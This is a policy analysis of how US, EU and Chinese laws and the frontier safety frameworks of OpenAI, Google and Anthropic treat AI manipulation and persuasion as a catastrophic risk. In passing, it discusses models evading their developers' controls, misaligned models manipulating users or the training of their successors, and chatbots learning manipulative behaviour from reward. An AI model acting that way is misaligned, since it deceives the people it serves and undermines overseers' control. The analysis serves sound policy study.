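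California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, comes closest to an exception. Besides mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, it covered other "grave harm to public safety and security". A lawyer could have tried to argue that this included a stolen election, but that would have been difficult because the bill required such harms to be comparable in severity to the others. SB 53 does not include the category, and CSIS sees a general trend in US bills towards narrower definitions.

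### Federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its definition of catastrophic risk resembles those in state law but drops the words "single incident", as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A developer might then have to add together the losses from many separate thefts by the same model. The election and the decline in trust would still fall outside the definition, because neither involves enough deaths or lost property.

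The same draft orders a study of how government pressures AI companies over content moderation, the ranking of information and model outputs. This may be the federal provision that comes closest to addressing epistemic harm, but it concerns manipulation by the government.

In July the two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which restored the single-incident wording, added cyber weapons to the weapons category, and replaced "expert-level" help with help that "is not publicly available". Its definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

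In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework lists four categories: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research and development.

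Politico published a confidential draft bill from the company in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That test is narrower than SB 53's because it leaves out autonomous theft. The investment fraud described above would not justify blocking a model unless it also involved a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

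Safety advocates attacked the draft, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The complaints Hashim (2026) sets out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* are about evaluators who need no licence, a court process that makes it hard to stop a dangerous model, and limits on state law. None is about the omission of manipulation. Even people who wanted a much tougher bill mostly argued about how to enforce the existing list.

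In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined further legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. These measures concern who checks a model and when training must stop, not which risks go on the list.

In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune have been preparing a bill whose text was not public when Semafor reported on it. Cruz described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which would make it narrower still.

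| Instrument | Status | Harm test | Is manipulation covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | No fixed number; distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Yes, by name |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | No, except as large autonomous theft or a means to a listed harm |
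| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or other grave harm to public safety | Not by name; the last category left a little room |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | 50 deaths or $1 billion | No |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Bill | 50 deaths or $1 billion | No |
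| Michigan HB 4668 | Bill | 100 deaths or $1 billion | No |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Close to SB 53, without the single incident | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Close to SB 53, with cyber weapons added | No, except as in SB 53 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked October 2026; under revision | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, before the government can block a model | No |

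### The reasons legislators gave

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a September 2025 hearing, is the fullest official explanation of the bill's scope. Its survey of the dangers of frontier models begins with persuasion. The staff cite research finding that chatbots can be more persuasive than humans, especially when they have personal information about the other person. They describe a secret experiment on Reddit in which chatbots posing as real people tried to change users' minds on contentious topics. They warn that this kind of exploitation could undermine democratic institutions if it happened at scale.

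Four pages later, the staff use "marginal risk" to explain which risks the bill covers. The idea comes from the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, and it refers to dangers from AI models beyond those society already accepts from earlier technologies, such as search engines. The staff argue that each kind of conduct in the definition would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. They don't apply the marginal-risk test to persuasion or say why they left it out.

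Marginal risk is a sensible test, but it does not by itself explain why SB 53 lists theft and extortion and leaves out manipulation. The argument for leaving it out might be that propaganda is old and that a campaign can write a misleading leaflet without expert knowledge. But theft and extortion are old too, and plenty of people commit them without expert knowledge. If they are on the list because a model can now commit them alone and on a large scale, the same reasoning could apply to persuasion.

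The other theme was evidence, and Newsom wrote in his veto message that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The staff analysis describes both widespread social harm by malicious actors and loss of human control as less established risks that are still under scientific debate. Yet the definition includes loss of control, so thin evidence cannot have been the only reason for leaving manipulation out.

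The analysis discusses politics more openly, listing changes made "to address opposition concerns". These include the exclusions for public information and share values, the removal of mandatory audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis does not list manipulation among the items removed.

In Washington, Trahan's stated reason for supporting the House draft helps explain which risks it lists. Trahan cited the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A lawmaker whose concern begins with hacking has little reason to consider persuasion.

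American ignorance of the European approach doesn't explain the omission either. CSIS notes that many of the same companies, civil society groups and researchers took part on both sides of the Atlantic. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the report of Newsom's expert group and was a vice chair for the EU code.

### Countable harm, traceable causes and votes

Supporters of the American approach can add several arguments that these documents do not make. One is that people can agree on whether 50 people have died, which matters to a developer facing penalties and to an attorney general who has to prove a violation. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, business groups complained that even "specific and substantial danger to public health or safety", a phrase in SB 53's whistleblower rules, was too subjective. They could have made that complaint much more easily about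 the EU's phrase "strategic distortion".

Critics can reply that SB 53 mostly requires forecasts. A developer that assesses its model for biological weapons risk has no deaths to count, because the attack has not happened and may never happen. The law's numerical threshold only sets how severe the predicted harm must be, and a legislature could set one for manipulation too, such as a million voters contacted by undisclosed bots. But that threshold would measure exposure, which is a poor substitute for harm.

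Unlike a death, which is a loss whatever its cause, a changed vote is a harm only if something was wrong with how it changed.

It is also hard to prove that a chatbot changed the result of an election, because many things affect the result and there is no way to see how people would have voted without the chatbot. After a cyberattack, investigators can examine logs and trace the damage to a particular system. The single-incident rule keeps developers from being held responsible for broad social trends to which they contributed only a little.

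This is a good reason not to hold a developer liable for a lost election, but a weaker reason not to require the developer to study the risk beforehand. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature endorses incident reporting because it lets the state monitor the effects of models after release. By leaving manipulation off, the state gathers no such information about a danger for which evidence is especially scarce, and the lack of evidence then becomes a reason to keep leaving it off.

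Another argument for leaving manipulation off is that narrower bills are easier to pass. CSIS observes that the most demanding state proposals failed while more modest ones became law. The Obernolte-Trahan draft does not mention manipulation, but it still drew opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A narrow list of risks can also hold a coalition together. Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, which campaign on media's effects on children, both supported SB 53.

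Feasibility explains why a legislator would accept the omission, but it is not evidence of how dangerous manipulation is. CSIS itself describes the most widely accepted measures as a "minimum common denominator". Federal law could also make the omission harder to undo. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would preserve laws on how people deploy and use AI. A state that wanted developers to assess manipulation might have to argue that manipulation is not a catastrophic risk and so falls outside the ban.

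### Free speech

The First Amendment gives American legislators a further reason for caution. It protects political speech most strongly, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court declined to treat false statements as a general exception to that protection. A rule against manipulation could restrict more speech than a rule against lies, since manipulation can consist entirely of true statements.

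A federal judge has struck down two California laws against election deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, audio or video. AB 2839, from September 2024, restricted the distribution of materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025 for restricting speech too broadly based on its content. The judge also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such material. That ruling was based on Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In Minnesota, another federal judge refused in January 2025 to suspend a similar law, but on procedural grounds, without deciding whether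 it was constitutional.

These rulings are only indirectly relevant to a frontier risk list, because the deepfake laws restricted particular messages and a duty to assess manipulation would not make any message illegal. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a closer precedent. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to speak on contested political questions. A developer ordered to publish how far its model distorts people's beliefs could make much the same argument.

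The developer might lose, because courts give states more room to require plain factual statements about a product, and a measured change in volunteers' answers looks more factual than a definition of hate speech. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech.

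A more serious worry is that a government could misuse the list. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and could last 45 days. If manipulation counted as a catastrophic risk, an administration could suspend a chatbot six weeks before an election on the grounds that it was distorting voters' beliefs. The developer could seek an expedited hearing and then go to court, but the election might be over before the developer won.

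That is a strong argument against making manipulation a ground for emergency suspension, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to test for it and report the results. Congress could require the testing and reporting without allowing suspension on that ground. SB 53 gives California no power to block a model in the first place.

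## Developers on both sides: OpenAI's removal and Google's addition

AI companies wrote their own risk lists before any legislature required them, and two of the largest have changed theirs in opposite directions. OpenAI listed persuasion in December 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Google added harmful manipulation in September 2025. The companies gave fairly similar reasons, so they disagree more about what a risk list is for than about the danger of manipulation.

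### OpenAI's persuasion scale

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) set out how it would test new models for catastrophic risks. It graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

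Persuasion was rated against human communication. A model rated low was about as persuasive as low-quality human writing, and one rated medium matched typical human writing, such as an average news article. A model rated high matched a "country-wide change agent", and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

The steps on this scale were very uneven. Most professional lobbyists and campaign managers fall between an average news article and a person who can sway a whole country, so a model could improve a great deal without leaving the medium grade. OpenAI had already rated GPT-4o medium in 2024. The scale also measured only how well a model persuaded people, so one that won them over with sound evidence would have scored the same as one that frightened them into agreeing. A high grade would therefore not have shown that the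 model manipulated anyone.

### The five criteria of version 2

OpenAI dropped the scale on 15 April 2025. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible.* OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
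2. *Measurable.* OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe.* A plausible scenario ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. *Net new.* Without frontier AI, and with tools like those of 2021, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors.
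5. *Instantaneous or irremediable.* People feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI says only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without naming the criterion they fail. It is most likely severity, because the same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher than California's, but a stolen election would probably fall below both unless it led to mass violence or economic collapse. OpenAI says that it chose a high threshold so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

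Persuasion also fits the measurability criterion poorly. OpenAI had tested for it since the first framework, but the criterion calls for a test that closely tracks severe harm, and changing a stranger's answers in a study is very different from causing mass violence.

Persuasion has a better claim to novelty than the long history of propaganda suggests, because the criterion counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously achieve it at that scale or cost. In 2021 no campaign could cheaply hold a tailored conversation with each of half a million voters.

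The last criterion excludes slow harms that people can still repair. It probably excludes a gradual drift in public opinion, but it does not exclude a war that a leader started on manipulated advice.

OpenAI applied a looser standard to AI self-improvement than to persuasion, making it a separate tracked category in the same revision. It describes the danger as a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". Nobody can count the casualties in that scenario either, and self-improvement would cause them at least as indirectly as mass persuasion would. One could argue in OpenAI's defense that self-improvement is easier to measure, since a lab can track how fast its own research goes.

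Version 2 also introduced "research categories" for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. For these, OpenAI commits to working out how the harm could come about, developing better tests, and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons into this group, partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. It left persuasion out, which is harder to justify than the decision to stop tracking it. Difficulty measuring persuasion would be a reason to include it, since the group is meant for capabilities that need better tests. Insufficient severity would justify leaving it out only if persuasion had little potential even to contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI offers no argument for that.

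Two research categories still cover some persuasion. The one for long-range autonomy includes "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving up access or information, and the one for undermining safeguards includes deception. In both cases, manipulation matters as a means to some other disaster, much as it does under SB 53.

### What OpenAI relies on instead

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, names three substitutes: the Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave; restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI adds that it studies its models' emotional effects on users. It also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that develops technical standards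 for recording where digital content came from, and has worked with legislators on provenance bills in Florida and California.

Provenance records can help someone who comes across a synthetic video on social media, but they do little for a person in a long conversation with a chatbot, who already knows where the words come from. The campaigning restrictions apply to customers who are open about what they are doing, and the investigations are meant to catch some of the others after they have started. None of these measures makes a release depend on how persuasive the model is or requires a measurement that OpenAI could compare across models.

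Investigations have one advantage over the old scale because they examine actual campaigns aimed at real people, which no test before release can do. OpenAI also argues that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". That is hard to dispute for ordinary propaganda, since one company cannot teach voters to check their sources.

### Would dangerous persuasion stay ordinary?

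Some critics objected immediately. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, as saying that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a narrower purpose. His complaint was general, but it matters for persuasion because a campaign that wanted a more persuasive model might well start by fine-tuning one on messages that had worked before.

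A more developed objection comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, and that other teams at OpenAI can deal with risks at the medium level. The objection concerns the top of the old scale. No social response could cope with a model that can talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, Mowshowitz argues, and even the high level is too dangerous for OpenAI to leave to others. A company should track such a risk long before it becomes a problem, because that is the purpose of a preparedness framework. (Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's own o3 model recommended restoring persuasion as at least a research category, which is amusing but weak evidence.)

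Mowshowitz is right about the critical level almost by definition. Society's remedies for bad persuasion depend on people, such as journalists who expose a lie, judges who overturn a result, and voters who change their minds. A model that could persuade almost anyone could persuade them too. The harm may be reversible when persuasion is about as strong as it has always been, but that is no reason to expect the same at the strength OpenAI itself described in 2023.

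It is much less clear that any model will ever be that persuasive. People can end the conversation, ask a friend or consult a rival model, so the limit may be well below that level. That uncertainty would be a good reason for OpenAI not to hold back its current models, but it is a weaker reason not to track the risk, since tracking is far less burdensome and is the only way to find out in advance whether the limit exists.

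### Google's threshold

Google organises its *Frontier Safety Framework* around critical capability levels (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google added a CCL for harmful manipulation in version 3.0, on 22 September 2025. It kept the CCL in version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026.

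A model reaches this level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes contexts, and if it is reasonable to expect additional harm at a severe scale as a result. A large effect on beliefs is not enough unless behaviour changes too, and a few large successes would not count as systematic. Google does not list the high-stakes contexts or give a figure for severe harm.

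Google specifies a baseline for measuring harm, which the EU code does not. For its misuse thresholds, Google compares the harm with what would happen in a world without generative AI. It therefore cannot say that a model falls short of the critical capability level (CCL) merely because rival models are just as persuasive.

Google classes manipulation as misuse, so the CCL is about people who exploit a model to do harm. A chatbot that manipulates users without anyone's instruction fits poorly in that category. Google's separate rules for misaligned models cover those that might escape human control or speed up AI research, so they don't cover a companion app that exploits users' loneliness.

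Google labels the CCL "exploratory", explaining that research on manipulation as a severe risk is "nascent" and that the company may substantially change both the threshold and its assessment of the risk. The framework sets out no lighter procedure for exploratory thresholds, so the label seems to be a warning that the threshold may change. Google can also drop the label as its thinking develops. It did so for misalignment in version 3.1, which merged that risk with AI research and added rules for safeguards and release, but it kept the label for manipulation.

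Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set these levels for CBRN threats and misalignment but not for manipulation, so a model that could do substantial but limited damage to an election might not reach any threshold.

For each CCL, Google recommends how securely developers should protect the model's weights, the numerical values needed to run a copy. A thief who obtained them could remove the safeguards. For manipulation, Google recommends "Security Level 2+" in version 3.1. This builds on the second level of a scale from the research organisation RAND and adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

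Google does not recommend a higher security level for harmful manipulation because it expects the harm to develop more slowly than in other scenarios and believes society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. It treats both as reasons to avoid security measures that would substantially slow innovation. Yet it recommends the same level for CBRN threats and cyberattacks. It accepts that theft could be highly damaging in the CBRN case, but thinks the people who would benefit most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. Google recommends a higher level only for its AI research thresholds.

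### The acceptance rule

Before a new frontier model's first external release, Google tests it against each threshold. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to catch models that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. If the model is still far from the CCL and the risk remains acceptable, the plan may just be to change the alert threshold.

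Google deems a model that reaches none of the thresholds to pose an acceptable risk, because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. If a model does reach the manipulation CCL, Google must write a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it outside the company. It can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. It can also consider whether comparable models are already available with weaker safeguards, which can help justify release but doesn't affect whether Google's model has reached the CCL.

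The rule depends on its thresholds, and manipulation has only one, which is set high. A model that uses guilt or fear in a large share of its conversations but rarely changes anyone's mind would regularly cause process harm and still stay below the CCL. If another model shifted people's opinions only slightly but had several hundred million users, Google might decide that the change in each person is not "substantial", and the model would then be acceptable under the rule whatever the total effect. Google does consider how models tend to behave when it first identifies risks, and it reviews evidence from models already in use. But its acceptance rule for misuse does not mention a model's propensities, while its rules for misaligned models do.

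### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic postponed a decision on whether to include persuasion in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In a footnote, the company recognised the potential dangers of highly persuasive models and said it was consulting experts, but judged the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. More research could remove that reason for leaving persuasion out, unlike OpenAI's.

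Fifteen months later, the July 2026 version still had no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It covers manipulation under misalignment, as something a model might do to its users or to the training of its successors. To argue that its systems are safe in such settings, a developer would probably need evidence that they are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. Anthropic is concerned here with how a model behaves, while Google considers what people could do by misusing one.

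Several other American companies left manipulation out of the frameworks they published in 2025. Microsoft's covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, while Amazon's covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta's July 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) used these versions of Meta's and xAI's frameworks in its comparison of company frameworks with the EU code.

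Regardless of what these public lists include, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and xAI must each give the AI Office a framework that includes manipulation for any model covered by the EU code's safety chapter, which they have signed. Meta has not signed it and has no such commitment.

Listing manipulation also has support in China. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a joint framework. It lists large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation as one of its main risk areas, alongside cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers must not allow and "yellow lines" as early warnings.

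### Separate documents for regulators

OpenAI signed the EU code, which appeared three months after the company had dropped persuasion. OpenAI then wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

OpenAI defines harmful manipulation there as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The opening words come from the EU code, but OpenAI leaves out the code's references to beliefs, high-stakes decision-makers and long conversations. All its examples are public campaigns, the kind of manipulation its investigators already look for.

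The document sets out three tiers, each with a description and examples, for cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control. Harmful manipulation has only a short paragraph. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says "this risk tier" may change substantially, but it doesn't describe a tier. It does not yet estimate the probability or severity of manipulation, as it does for the other three risks. It believes monitoring after release may address the problem better than testing models beforehand.

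This seems inconsistent with the code's requirement of a measurable tier for each of the four risks. However, the published text is a summary, and the AI Office may have received more. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory but wrote them anyway, so immaturity alone does not explain the lack of manipulation tiers. It could have written rough ones. METR's sample framework for a hypothetical signatory has tiers for all four risks.

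OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities under the framework in Astra, a forthcoming model. A critical finding triggers safeguards even during development, but persuasion can no longer lead to one.

Anthropic also keeps two documents. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and said the framework would also serve for other regulatory requirements. In the announcement, Anthropic listed the risks of cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, the list on its transparency page also included harmful manipulation, and the page described a tiered system for testing models against these risks. The addition came shortly before the Commission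 gained its enforcement powers in August, though Anthropic does not give this as the reason on the page. When it announced that it would sign the EU code, Anthropic had singled out CBRN weapons and the value of transparency.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore cover manipulation in the documents they write for regulators but give it no threshold in the ones that express their own priorities. This suggests the EU code has had some effect, since OpenAI added manipulation to one list after recently removing it from another. But the manipulation entry in OpenAI's new document has too little detail for a reader to predict which model the company would hold back.

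### What slower harm implies

Google states that manipulation does its damage more slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI states only that many of the solutions lie with society. Its criterion about immediate or irremediable harm suggests that it agrees about speed, but it never says that persuasion fails this criterion.

The two companies reach different conclusions from these similar premises because they apply them at different stages. OpenAI considers how quickly a harm would occur and whether it could be remedied when deciding whether to track a risk. Google lists the risk first, then treats slower harm and social defences as reasons to limit the burden of the precautions.

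OpenAI's order has some merit. Every listed risk takes up the time of testers and senior staff, and a poor test may do harm if a good score reassures people who should be worried. A short list also makes it harder for a company to hide weak work on biological weapons risks behind extensive work on less severe ones.

Google's order still seems better suited to manipulation. Slow harm leaves time to respond only if somebody notices it, and gradual changes in belief are easy to miss. Social defences also depend on warning, because schools, newspapers and election officials can't prepare for more persuasive models if no developer has measured how persuasive they are. Google's own framework falls short here because it promises little public warning. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities, and it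 may consider telling other organisations.

In practice, the two companies are closer than their lists of risks suggest. Google has committed to testing models for manipulation before release and to writing a safety case if a model reaches a threshold, which Google may still change. OpenAI makes no such commitment in its Preparedness Framework and relies mainly on setting rules for its customers and catching those who break them.

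## The case for regulating conduct and use instead of model capability

OpenAI's preference for usage rules and investigations fits a wider view that lawmakers should regulate those who decide how a model's output is used and distributed. These include companies that build products on models, platforms that carry messages, campaigners who pay for them, and developers once they run products of their own. On this view, whether a message manipulates anyone depends on who sends it, who reads it and through which product, and a developer testing a model before release knows little about any of these. The same paragraph about immigration could be a student's debating exercise, a candidate's leaflet or one of 50,000 messages from fake accounts.

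The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general argument in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. They use phishing as one example. A model that drafts a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a criminal, so the better defences are downstream, in tools such as email filters. The argument applies well to political campaigns, where much depends on who paid for a message and whether they disclosed it. It applies less well to a chatbot that manipulates its own users, because a single company often supplies the model, the product and the instructions, and keeps the logs.

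### The AI Act's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems whatever their capabilities. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
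2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A mediocre model can meet all four criteria if the product is designed cynically, while a very persuasive model in an honestly designed product meets only the first.

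The Commission reads "purposefully" as describing the technique rather than requiring intent. The ban can therefore cover a system that learned manipulative behaviour from its training data, or from human feedback that rewarded it, even if nobody intended that result. Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm.

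Most of the difficulty is in the fourth condition, significant harm, which the Act does not define. Under the guidelines, the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and authorities should consider its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the victims are. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of suicide could qualify. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking would not, because the discomfort is temporary and the users benefit. Process harm alone therefore never meets the condition.

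EU consumer law has no such threshold. It prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, and the EU's top court has held that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way. But the law protects people only in their dealings with businesses.

Although the ban concerns conduct, the European Commission also expects developers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation before release and to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts. National authorities enforce the ban, anyone can complain to them, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The penalties took effect in August 2025, as CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* explains.

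### Labels

Article 50 of the Act imposes lighter duties that do not depend on harm. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Those who use AI to make deepfakes, or to write certain texts on matters of public interest, must label the result. The Commission thinks such labels reduce the risk of deception but accepts that a deceptive technique may still work on people who have seen the label. A label also doesn't show whose interests a chatbot serves.

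A separate EU regulation on political advertising requires disclosure of political advertisements and of how the advertiser targeted them, including any use of AI. Advertisers can target people online only with data collected from those people and with their explicit consent. They cannot profile people using sensitive data, which includes political opinions.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, comes closest to a frontier-style risk assessment without a capability threshold. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess the systemic risks arising from the design, functioning and use of their services every year, and before launching a feature likely to affect those risks. The assessment must cover "any actual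 or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). The companies must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, undergo an independent audit and publish the reports.

Because the trigger is audience size, nobody has to establish how persuasive anything is. The harm doesn't have to involve manipulation either. A ranking system that ranked small political parties' posts low could have a negative effect on civic discourse even if every post it showed was honest.

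On 31 August 2026, the Commission brought ChatGPT under these duties as a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot to come under the law, according to Schumacher's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026). The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that OpenAI could be fined up to 6% of global revenue if it fails to comply.

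ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat that does not necessarily search the web. It argues that OpenAI may have to assess the chat as a "related system", but the Commission has not settled this. If the Commission decides that the chat is not a related system, OpenAI would have to study how ChatGPT chooses its sources on an election candidate, but perhaps not how it argues about the candidate without searching.

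### American and Chinese rules for chatbots

New York and California have regulated AI companions, a use of AI that bears on manipulation. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires operators to remind users, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that the companion is not human. California requires a notice where a reasonable person might be misled into thinking the companion is human, with regular reminders for minors. It also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early version of SB 243 would have made operators take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique familiar from gambling. Legislators dropped that provision, which was the part of the bill most directly concerned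 with manipulation.

More than two dozen states also have laws on election deepfakes, and many of these laws allow deepfakes that are labeled. In Washington State, a candidate can sue over an undisclosed synthetic depiction in a campaign message. Courts have ruled against some of these laws on free-speech grounds. The laws also concern fabricated images, audio and video, so they have little bearing on text conversations. California's 2018 bot law is more relevant to those. It prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence their votes, but an operator can avoid liability by disclosing the bot.

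Consumer protection law is much broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choice. It does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them.

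China's approach goes further towards banning the technique itself. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The draft would forbid emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health, and the use of misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. Providers could not make psychological control or addiction a design goal. They would have to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment.

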